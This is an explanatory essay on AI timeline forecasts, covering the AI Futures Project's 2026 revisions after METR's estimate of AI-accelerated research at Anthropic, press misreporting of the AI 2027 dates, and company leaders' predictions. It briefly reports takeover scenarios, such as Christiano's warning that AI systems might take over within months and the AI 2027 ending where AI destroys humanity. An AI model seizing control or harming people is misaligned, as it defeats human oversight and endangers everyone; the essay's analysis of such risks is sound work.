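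Five days later Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor is 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or 1.72. The same calculation gives factors from 1.24 to 2.6 across the range of overall rates that METR found plausible.

A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress usually takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress this much about five months later than November 2026. Even the version of the team's August forecasts with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the earliest dates, put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

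All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the probabilities would be lower for anyone who thinks a slowdown fairly likely. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change.

Neither milestone is superintelligence by the team's own definition, since a TED-AI need only match the top experts.

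### The extrapolations behind 2027

The November post includes several simple extrapolations, and their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher differ by more than a year.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
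| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The calculation for research taste gives two dates, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The index method gives December if employees' reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI didn't speed up research at all until twelve months earlier. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if better software can drive an intelligence explosion without more computing power. The team inferred from this that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive sometime in 2027.

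Most of the simple methods leave out the further acceleration that more automation would bring, so their dates are too late if that acceleration is large. The dates could also be too early, because employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Several of the methods draw on data from the same company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

The February 2027 date needs particular caution. Filtering discards the simulation runs that don't match METR's finding, but it doesn't change the model's structure. With Kokotajlo's inputs, it discards more than 96% of the runs. Those that remain tend to have extreme settings, such as AI that already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure was wrong, the remaining runs might be no better a guide to 2027 than the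 discarded ones. When the team also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model gave a later date, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in a typical run chosen on the November figure alone. The team looked into why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

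### Can outsiders check METR's estimate?

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its general conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot examine the data behind those conclusions. METR added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure about it.

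Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised an analysis by Anthropic in the following weeks.

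An earlier Anthropic document gives METR's estimate some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just under 2, though Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic and METR used much the same data, so their agreement doesn't rule out a flaw in the data.

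The published part of METR's analysis allows for a smaller effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the method gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the last figure was lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. If AI accounted for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That would be far less surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose views Kokotajlo draws on, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

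### Do better test scores mean faster research?

METR warned that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Redwood Research's comparison of time horizons makes this concern more serious, since AI does much better on easily checked software tasks than on tasks inside AI companies. METR also thought that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But it noted that its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

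Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had raised a related objection in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Those tasks are closer to the work of a Superhuman AI Researcher than the tests in a general index are. If results on them stay flat while the index climbs, the index may be a poor guide to when AI can replace researchers.

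Naam wrote before METR's report and about a different company, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict it. AI can also speed up research without completing whole tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, although there were signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more. But assisting researchers is far short of making a company prefer to do without them, and the 2027 forecast requires AI to get there in about a year.

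METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. This supports the team's decision to extend the recent trends. But METR was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Mowshowitz's lower probability

Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought the team had gone too far. On his blog, thezvi, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody had acted to slow progress. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility, and noted that small differences in the rate of acceleration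 can greatly change the date.

His disagreement with the team is partly about how much new information the METR report contained. It changed his mind only slightly because he had already taken seriously what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress, including Anthropic's estimate, published six weeks earlier, of a speed-up of at least 1.5. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months. A forecaster who had given the companies' claims more weight in August would have had less to revise in November, but would also have been relying on companies with a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress.

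Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, reacted more strongly to the report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. His warning is about losing control, which could happen before or after AI meets the team's definition of superintelligence.

Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" more broadly than the AI Futures Project does, applying it to a system that can fully automate AI research as well as to one that can do all digital work. His "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027 therefore covers the team's SAR and TED-AI milestones. A reader who took it as a forecast of ASI in the team's sense would overestimate what he expects that year.

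## How the press reported the AI 2027 dates

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that the team behind *AI 2027* had postponed superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had in fact moved his median date for AGI by about two and a half years. In November the team announced that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all, and the defence news site Defense One ran a headline that superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year". The press made mistakes in January, but the team had made them more likely by putting its most likely year in the title and its medians elsewhere.

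### Why the title says 2027

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, as it had been since December 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. His main reason, quoted in the AI Futures Project's published history of its members' forecasts, was an argument by Eli Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic about how much AI would still lack once it did well on standard tests. Lifland's median fell from 2038 to 2031 while the team was writing.

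Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He said that other members of the team had median forecasts in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they saw about an 80% chance of AI progressing more slowly.

The most probable arrival year can also be an early one. In the invented table near the start, 2027 has a higher probability than any other year, but only 15%, so arrival in 2027 would be earlier than in 85% of cases. When a forecast is this spread out, its most probable year will usually turn out to be wrong, even if the probabilities are accurate.

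The authors almost had to choose a year, because the events in a story need dates. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said they had tried to depict what seemed most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they made themselves pick one specific goal for the AI systems, though he recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

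The foreword to AI 2027 describes the scenario as one of many possible futures, but Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't add the sentence identifying 2027 as their single most likely year until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Journalists who opened the page in January 2026 could have read that sentence, but by then many people knew the scenario by its title.

### The reports that superintelligence had moved to 2034

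The team released a new model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* correctly said that the original scenario treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. It then reported "about a three-year delay" and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. These figures are inconsistent, because the article had said that superintelligence arrived in late 2027 in the original scenario, and a three-year delay would move that to 2030.

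The Independent also quoted a social media post by Kokotajlo, which it presented as his explanation of the December revision. According to the team's history of its forecasts, he wrote the post in November, before the new model came out. In the quoted passage, he also wrote "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which the article should have accounted for in its comparison.

Other outlets reported the revision more simply. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, wrote that it pushed the expected arrival of superintelligence to 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end.

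The most exaggerated report came from the Argentine site Ekko Noticias. *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and that the authors were now retracting their predictions. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and the AI destroys humanity in only one of the two endings, not until about 2030.

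The year 2034 came from the model's website. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), gave the full dates shown there as May 2031 for an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming, and July 2034 for superintelligence. He described these as representative values from a probabilistic model and warned that the events were not certain to happen in those months. But he used "AGI" for the Automated Coder in his headline, and he put the delay at about four years.

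### What had changed

The AI Futures Project responded with a post that sorted the mistakes by outlet.

| Mistake | Outlets the team named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the team had been confident about 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's date from median inputs | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | The Washington Post |
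| Presenting a date calculated from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The last mistake arose because the website used Lifland's median inputs by default. A note in the corner of the page said so, but the reports were about Kokotajlo, the better-known of the two. July 2034 wasn't Lifland's own forecast for superintelligence either. After he adjusted the model, his median for AGI was January 2035, and by the team's definitions superintelligence can't arrive before AGI.

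A fair comparison of forecasts made on two dates uses the same person, milestone and statistic for both. The team's longest record of forecasts is for AGI, which it defines here as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the press | 2027, modal year | July 2034, model's date for superintelligence | About 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
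| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The calculation treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as Lifland does. The press was right that the authors now expected AI to progress more slowly, but the delay appeared two to three times as long as it was.

Much of Kokotajlo's change was also already public. His median had reached the end of 2029 by August 2025, and in November he was telling people "around 2030". When the new model came out, his forecast moved by less than a year from what he had recently said in public. A reader of the January stories would have thought he had held to 2027 until the new calculations forced him to abandon it.

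The team accepted some of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. It also wrote to the publications' general contact addresses, but only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

### The delay story after the dates moved again

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The change reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's delay since the scenario's publication, and a bit less than half of Lifland's.

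The same month, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) told business readers that there was one year to go "until that prophesied AGI moment". Two paragraphs later it said the authors had pushed AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032. That range matches the authors' medians for an Automated Coder before their April update (late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland), so the article may have confused that milestone with AGI. Its main argument, that companies were slow to absorb the AI they already had, didn't depend on either date.

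In July, the team published an essay called *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) explained that it proposed slowing AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040. That year was a target, whereas 2027 had been the team's most likely date, so someone who saw only the titles could think the forecast had moved by thirteen years.

The January version was still circulating that autumn. On 12 October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had in fact been 2028 before the scenario came out and December 2030 in January, and he had since moved it earlier. Voss gave the old modal year, 2027, as Kokotajlo's earlier median, and the model's date for superintelligence, 2034, as his new median for AGI.

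In August the team had told readers that its forecasts had become only slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" in them because their methods and evidence had noticeably improved. Less than three months later they made their largest revision since the scenario came out.

### The headlines of November 2026

The November post by Lifland and colleagues had "After All" in its title, which suggests that they had once expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, given up the idea and returned to it. That was roughly true of Kokotajlo before February 2025, but when the scenario came out, he and his co-authors all had medians later than 2027. They were more confident about 2027 in November 2026 than when they published the scenario.

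The title kept the forecasters' year and softened the claim with "Looks Like". It replaced the milestone they had dated, a Superhuman AI Researcher, with the explosion they expect such a system to start, and left out the condition that nobody deliberately slows progress.

Nine days later, Defense One ran a headline attributing to experts the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The headline used a more advanced milestone than the team's and gave no probability or condition. The team's forecasters had put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Superintelligence by their definition is harder to build, so none of them could consistently give it a higher chance than they gave TED-AI.

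Some experts use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, said that AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field would exist "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year". That description is close to the definition of TED-AI, but in his subtitle he writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would probably have said it was most of a decade away.

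| Title or headline | Milestone | Wording of the probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Intelligence explosion in 2027 | "Looks like" | None |
| Patel, 13 November (subtitle) | Superintelligence by 2030 | "Expect" | None |
| Croxton, 19 November | Superintelligence "as soon as next year" | "May" | None |

Patel gives 2030 as the year he expects and 2027 as a plausible early case. A journalist could accurately quote him for either year, but the headlines would sound very different.

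Mother Jones chose a headline without a date, asking whether the AI safety community was right to be "increasingly freaked out". Its article opened with three alarmed quotations, including Kokotajlo's. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The qualifier "naively" means extending a trend without asking what might interrupt it. Paul Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that in six months there would be either a disaster that killed very large numbers of people or an overthrow of the government. He gave no percentage, and the catastrophe he described need not coincide with any of the milestones above.

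The magazine then gave reasons for doubt. It called a government overthrow within six months an outlier view, and described the AI safety community as a small world where, for instance, Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Someone who helped write METR's report on the company received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR said that a person in that position would now have to step aside, and that it takes no money from AI companies.

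Mother Jones also reported new research from OpenAI, which included fuller published data than METR's report. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, though many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. A similar measurement from a second company is stronger evidence against a general acceleration than doubts about METR's independence are. But OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders see its progress, and AI could be speeding up one company's research more than another's.

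### What readers infer from "may" and "as soon as"

"As soon as next year" gives the early end of a range without its probability. In August Kokotajlo had given an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, with a median of November 2027. A reporter could accurately have written that it might arrive "as soon as January" or that it "may not arrive until 2030", but readers would not have learned the median from either phrase.

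Everyday speech about what "can" happen works in a similar way. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková reported in *Can > Will* (2013) that speakers use "can" for extreme outcomes, while listeners tend to think those outcomes fairly probable. A shop assistant who says a laptop battery can last ten hours may mean that the best ones do, but the customer may expect about ten hours from an ordinary one.

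If "may arrive as soon as next year" has the same effect, a forecaster could mean a 10% chance and readers could take it to mean something closer to 50%. Readers might allow for this, because "as soon as" marks the end of a range more clearly than "can" does. They would still have to guess how far the range extends, which for AI forecasts can be decades.

The phrase "may arrive as soon as 2027" can also understate a forecast. The team thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would *probably* arrive in 2027, and the phrase would have been too weak for that. Because it fits a 5% chance and a 60% chance equally well, a reader can't tell whether the writer has exaggerated the forecast or toned it down.

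### The case for a single year

According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, and it caused a stir among AI researchers and in the media. Alexander had hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. It is hard to say how much of its success was due to the year, since it was also a detailed story by a former OpenAI employee whose earlier predictions had held up well. Still, a date less than two years away probably made the subject feel more urgent than a range from 2027 to the 2030s would have.

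A dated claim is also easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they had worked hard to make the scenario's predictions concrete and falsifiable, and in February 2026 they graded the ones for 2025. They estimated progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, using their main methods of combining the numerical predictions. When the predictions were not first grouped by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they thought this a worse measure. The individual predictions are public, so readers can dispute that choice.

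Most of this benefit came from the many dated predictions inside the scenario. The title year adds little, because even the most likely year, if its probability is fairly low, will probably be wrong whether the forecaster is good or bad. Checking a forecast can also take longer than its date suggests. Redwood Research expected Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 to be clearly proven wrong by the middle of that year, but noted that it could take longer to tell if companies kept their most powerful systems to themselves.

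Press descriptions of the authors show that they lost credibility. After they revised their forecast by two or three years, articles said that they had retracted their predictions or postponed the end of humanity. No one seems to have measured how much trust they lost. The loss probably matters most among people who know the forecast only from headlines, since they have seen 2027 replaced by 2034 and then return, with no sign that the first and last dates were different kinds of forecast.

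In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that people should worry less about past failed predictions and more about what happens next. He called a plan bad if it assumed more time than 2027 allowed, or if it depended on the crucial events happening in 2027 and had no fallback. That is sensible advice for planners, but following it means keeping two possibilities in mind, which a single year in a title discourages.

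The authors had a good reason to draw attention to an early date, because they wanted governments and companies to prepare for it. If the original foreword had noted that 2027 was the most likely year and that the lead author's median was 2028, the date would have drawn almost as much attention, and the January comparison would have been harder to get wrong.

The November title leaves out the forecast's assumption that nobody would deliberately slow progress, which could cause similar trouble. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they get a pause and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, their forecast will not have failed, but people who remember only the title will probably count it as a second missed date.

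## Altman's "few thousand days" and other dates from company leaders

Unlike the AI Futures Project, the heads of AI companies usually give a date in an essay or interview without explaining how they arrived at it. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Readers have to convert his figure to years to compare it with other forecasts, and several news outlets converted it badly.

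### From days to dates

Altman made the prediction on 23 September 2024 in *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay on his personal website. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there."

| Days from 23 September 2024 | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 20 June 2027 |
| 2,000 | 5.5 | 16 March 2030 |
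| 3,000 | 8.2 | 10 December 2032 |
| 5,000 | 13.7 | 2 June 2038 |

Altman's "few thousand days" could reasonably mean anywhere from about 2,000 to 5,000 days, a range of more than eight years that runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

He also hedged the claim, calling it "possible" without giving a probability and adding that "it may take longer" without setting an upper limit. He was confident only that superintelligence would arrive eventually, so his statement would not be false even if it had not arrived by June 2038.

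Some journalists reported Altman's uncertainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* included his admission that superintelligence might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, converted 2,000 and 5,000 days into years for Fortune readers and called Altman's phrase "pretty open-ended", although the headline added "just".

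Others made superintelligence sound nearer or more certain:

- TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence* kept "could" in the headline, but opened by putting humanity "on the brink of a superintelligence revolution".
- OODA Loop, a technology news site, wrote "within the next decade", which leaves out everything after September 2034.
- SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reported that the world "will have" superintelligence in a few thousand days, and reduced "it may take longer" to "a tad longer".
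- VentureBeat converted a single thousand days, got 2.7 years, and called this much sooner than "the five years most experts give out".

VentureBeat's conversion gives June 2027, almost three years before the start of the period Altman named. Its comparison with experts was also wrong, at least for AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 in the AI Impacts survey published that January.

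### Dates from five leaders

Many company leaders have given dates for AGI or another milestone rather than for superintelligence. jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, collected many of those made in 2025 and judged the ones whose dates had passed. Fortune (2025) reported a date that Altman gave the German newspaper Die Welt, and Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported one from his interview with Time. The table also includes a 2023 post by OpenAI, two essays by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a CNBC report on Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The last column shows where each forecast stood in early December 2026.

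| Speaker | Said in | Milestone | Date given | Wording | Fallen due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Superintelligence | Within ten years | Possible | No |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | A few thousand days (2030–2038) | "Possible" | No |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI | By January 2029, the end of the president's term | "Probably" | No |
| Altman | September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | By 2030 | "Very surprised" if not | No |
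| Altman | August 2026 | A system inside OpenAI that he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Would have it | Within weeks |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" | At the end of 2027 |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | 3–6 months | No hedge | Yes: judged false |
| Amodei | 2026 | "Powerful AI", able to do most or all jobs | "Much less than 5 years" | "I suspect" | No |
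| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI that invents scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did | 3–5 years (2028–2030) | "Probably" | No |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI | 5–10 years (2030–2035) | Will "start to emerge" | No |
| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | "Probably" | Yes: judged mostly false |
| Musk | 2025 | Digital superintelligence | 2025, otherwise 2026 | "For sure" by 2026 | Within weeks |
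| Zuckerberg | 2025 | AI writing most of the code for some of Meta's AI work | 12–18 months | "I would guess" | In 2026, by jessicata's reckoning; not yet judged |

None of these statements includes a numerical probability. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was predicting how his own company would write software, which would require far less than superintelligence.

The two predictions that jessicata judged both did badly, but two are too few to show much about leaders in general. The verdicts are also one person's, and the one on Amodei's prediction is open to dispute. A commenter thought Amodei might have meant lines of code, which AI was already producing in large numbers. jessicata replied that code deployed by large technology companies was a better measure, and that AI's share of it was probably below 90%. jessicata also warned that people who make bold near-term predictions tend to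 be those who expect the most from AI.

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expected AI to overtake any single human in 2025. That prediction failed, and in 2025 he was certain that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who expect fast progress, thought that even a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably not arrive until 2027.

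Altman's dates for superintelligence have been steadier. Ten years from May 2023 is May 2033, well inside the period he named in 2024. His use of the word "superintelligence" has changed more. VentureBeat took its definition, AI "vastly smarter than humans", from OpenAI's earlier statements. In the Die Welt interview, Altman said that AI would plausibly make discoveries beyond unaided humans in "another couple of years", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. This standard is much lower, since a system could meet it in a single science.

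Fortune republished the Die Welt story in June 2026 as *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The new version changed "as soon as 2026" to "as soon as this year" and dated the interview to late 2025. It left "another couple of years" in the quotation, so a reader who counted from June 2026 would get 2028, although Altman was counting from September 2025.

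Altman doesn't think superintelligence will quickly follow AGI, so his dates for AGI need separate treatment. Alex Heath reported in The Verge that in December 2024 Altman expected AGI sooner than most people did, but thought it would "matter much less" and that a "long continuation" would lead from it to superintelligence. In 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". The next year he told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built it, then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks and his concession that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs".

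The December 2026 deadline will not be easy to judge either, because Altman promised a system inside his company that he himself would call AGI, and the company does not have to let anyone else test it.

### Knowledge and interest

Unlike outside forecasters, leaders of AI companies see models months before the public does and know how much computing power they have ordered. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman has said OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5 but couldn't release them because it lacked the infrastructure. OpenAI had also aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considered the goal met in August, with a model the company had not yet released. Outsiders who see the same data can come to share the insiders' view, as METR largely did after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

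However, leaders also benefit when people believe their forecasts. When Altman published his essay, OpenAI was reportedly raising $6–6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and VentureBeat noted that some people suspected a connection. A company that seems close to superintelligence can attract investors more easily and offer recruits a part in something historic. An early date also supports requests to governments. Altman's essay argued for building far more computing infrastructure, and Amodei gave his date of 2026–2027 in an essay on export controls. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Altman's essay "a sales piece, not a work of science". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted Altman's confidence with a debate within the industry about whether AI could deliver what had been promised.

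An interest in early dates doesn't make them false. It makes them weaker evidence, because a leader might have given the same date anyway. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2035. A leader would publicly predict this with 90% probability if it were true and 80% probability if it were false. (All of these numbers are invented.) After hearing the prediction, the listener should put the chance at

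(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.43, or 43%.

The prediction raises the estimate by only three points. If the same leader said that superintelligence would *not* arrive by 2035, the estimate should fall to 25%, because leaders rarely say this and are twice as likely to say it when it is true. For the same reason, Altman's remark about medium-sized breakthroughs is more informative than his claim to have basically built AGI.

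Company leaders also have incentives to avoid predicting early dates. Warnings that superintelligence is near may bring regulation and frighten off some customers. Altman's prediction that AGI would come soon and change little avoids much of this difficulty, since it gives investors the prospect of progress while reassuring everyone else. Because the incentives are mixed, it is hard to correct for a leader's interest by adding a few years to the date.

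Inside knowledge can't explain all the dates in the table either. Musk and Hassabis both see unreleased models, but in 2025 Musk was sure superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026, while Hassabis expected AGI, an earlier milestone, to start emerging in 2030 or later. At least one of them badly misjudged what those models implied. Unreleased models are also a much better guide to the next year or two than to the 2030s. Altman's access to OpenAI's lab in 2024 gave him good reason to be confident about the models of 2025, but little basis for predicting what would happen 3,000 days later.

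The most useful evidence on whether company leaders' forecasts reflect knowledge or self-interest would be a record of their short-range predictions, with clear definitions and probabilities, scored against outsiders' predictions. If the leaders' private information is valuable, they should beat outsiders by the widest margin on questions about the next year. OpenAI's research intern would count in their favour if someone other than OpenAI had judged it.

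Private documents would also help. If a leader gives investors one date and plans around another, the first is probably a sales pitch. Anthropic's private estimate on a related question, how much AI speeds up research, was close to its public one, which is mildly reassuring. Big investments are weaker evidence than they look, because a company can profit from a new data centre without building a superintelligence.

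The best sources may be people who have seen the same systems as company leaders and gain nothing from predicting an early date, such as outside evaluators or former employees without shares. But former employees who speak in public are not a random sample, because those who left out of alarm have more to say.

### Does it matter that Altman counted in days?

Lewis and Oyserman (2015), in *When Does the Future Begin?*, tested whether people treat the future differently when they think about it in small units. In three of their seven studies, 386 American adults imagined saving for a child's college education or for their own retirement. Half read that the event was 18, 30 or 40 years away, and the others read the same period as 6,570, 10,950 or 14,600 days. Each person then said, in the unit they had read, when they should start saving. People who read days planned to start saving four times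 sooner, but did not plan to save more.

The units of the answer may explain part of this result. Someone who means to start in three months can write "90" when asked for days, but has to write a fraction or round to 0 or 1 when asked for years. Rounding up makes a short delay look long.

The first two studies are closer to a forecast, because participants didn't know when the event would happen. For example, they read that someone was shopping for a birthday present and guessed when the party was. Adults who answered in days put it 5.4 days away on average, while those who answered in months put it 31.6 days away. For a wedding someone was saving for, the averages were 9 months when people answered in months and 18 months when they answered in years. Lewis and Oyserman conclude that people take a small unit as a sign that an event is near. But 31.6 days is almost exactly one month, so many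 of those who answered in months may have written "1".

The unit made little difference in two further studies, which avoid the rounding problem because everyone answered on the same scale. In one, 400 people rated college or retirement as equally distant whether the time was given in days or years. But they also gave similar ratings to events 18, 30 and 40 years away, so the scale was probably too crude to detect an effect. In the other, giving the time in days made people feel slightly more connected to their future selves, and people who felt more connected were more willing to wait for money. The direct correlation between the unit and that willingness was close to zero (0.035 in absolute value). The savings result seems to have no published replications.

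The evidence on calendar dates is stronger. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (2005), Read, Frederick and colleagues asked people in London, mostly students, to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as £370 in September or £450 the following June. Some saw calendar dates, and others saw the same waits in months or weeks. The table shows how often they chose the larger, later sum, or implied that they would.

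| Experiment | People | Calendar date | Delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between imaginary sums | 86 | 59% | 27% (months), 19% (weeks) | – |
| Filling in a missing sum or time | 160 | 48% | 24% | – |
| Choice with a chance of real payment | 59 | 65% | 22% | – |
| Choice, with a third group shown both | 88 | 40% | 19% | 21% |

People were at least about twice as willing to wait when they were given a date instead of the equivalent delay. The last row suggests that when they see both, they respond mainly to the delay. The difference between weeks and months in the first row could easily be chance, and it doesn't suggest that smaller units make a wait seem shorter.

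Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, say that other researchers have replicated this effect several times. They also tested one explanation for it, that a period seems shorter when people see only its end date. In two online experiments, 140 and 80 participants saw a date and a number of days and quickly judged which was nearer or further off. A date seemed as far away as a delay that was 17% shorter in the first experiment and 7% shorter in the second. The second figure is more reliable because the first experiment compared too narrow a range of periods. The task didn't involve money, so the effect doesn't depend on people's attitudes to waiting for a reward.

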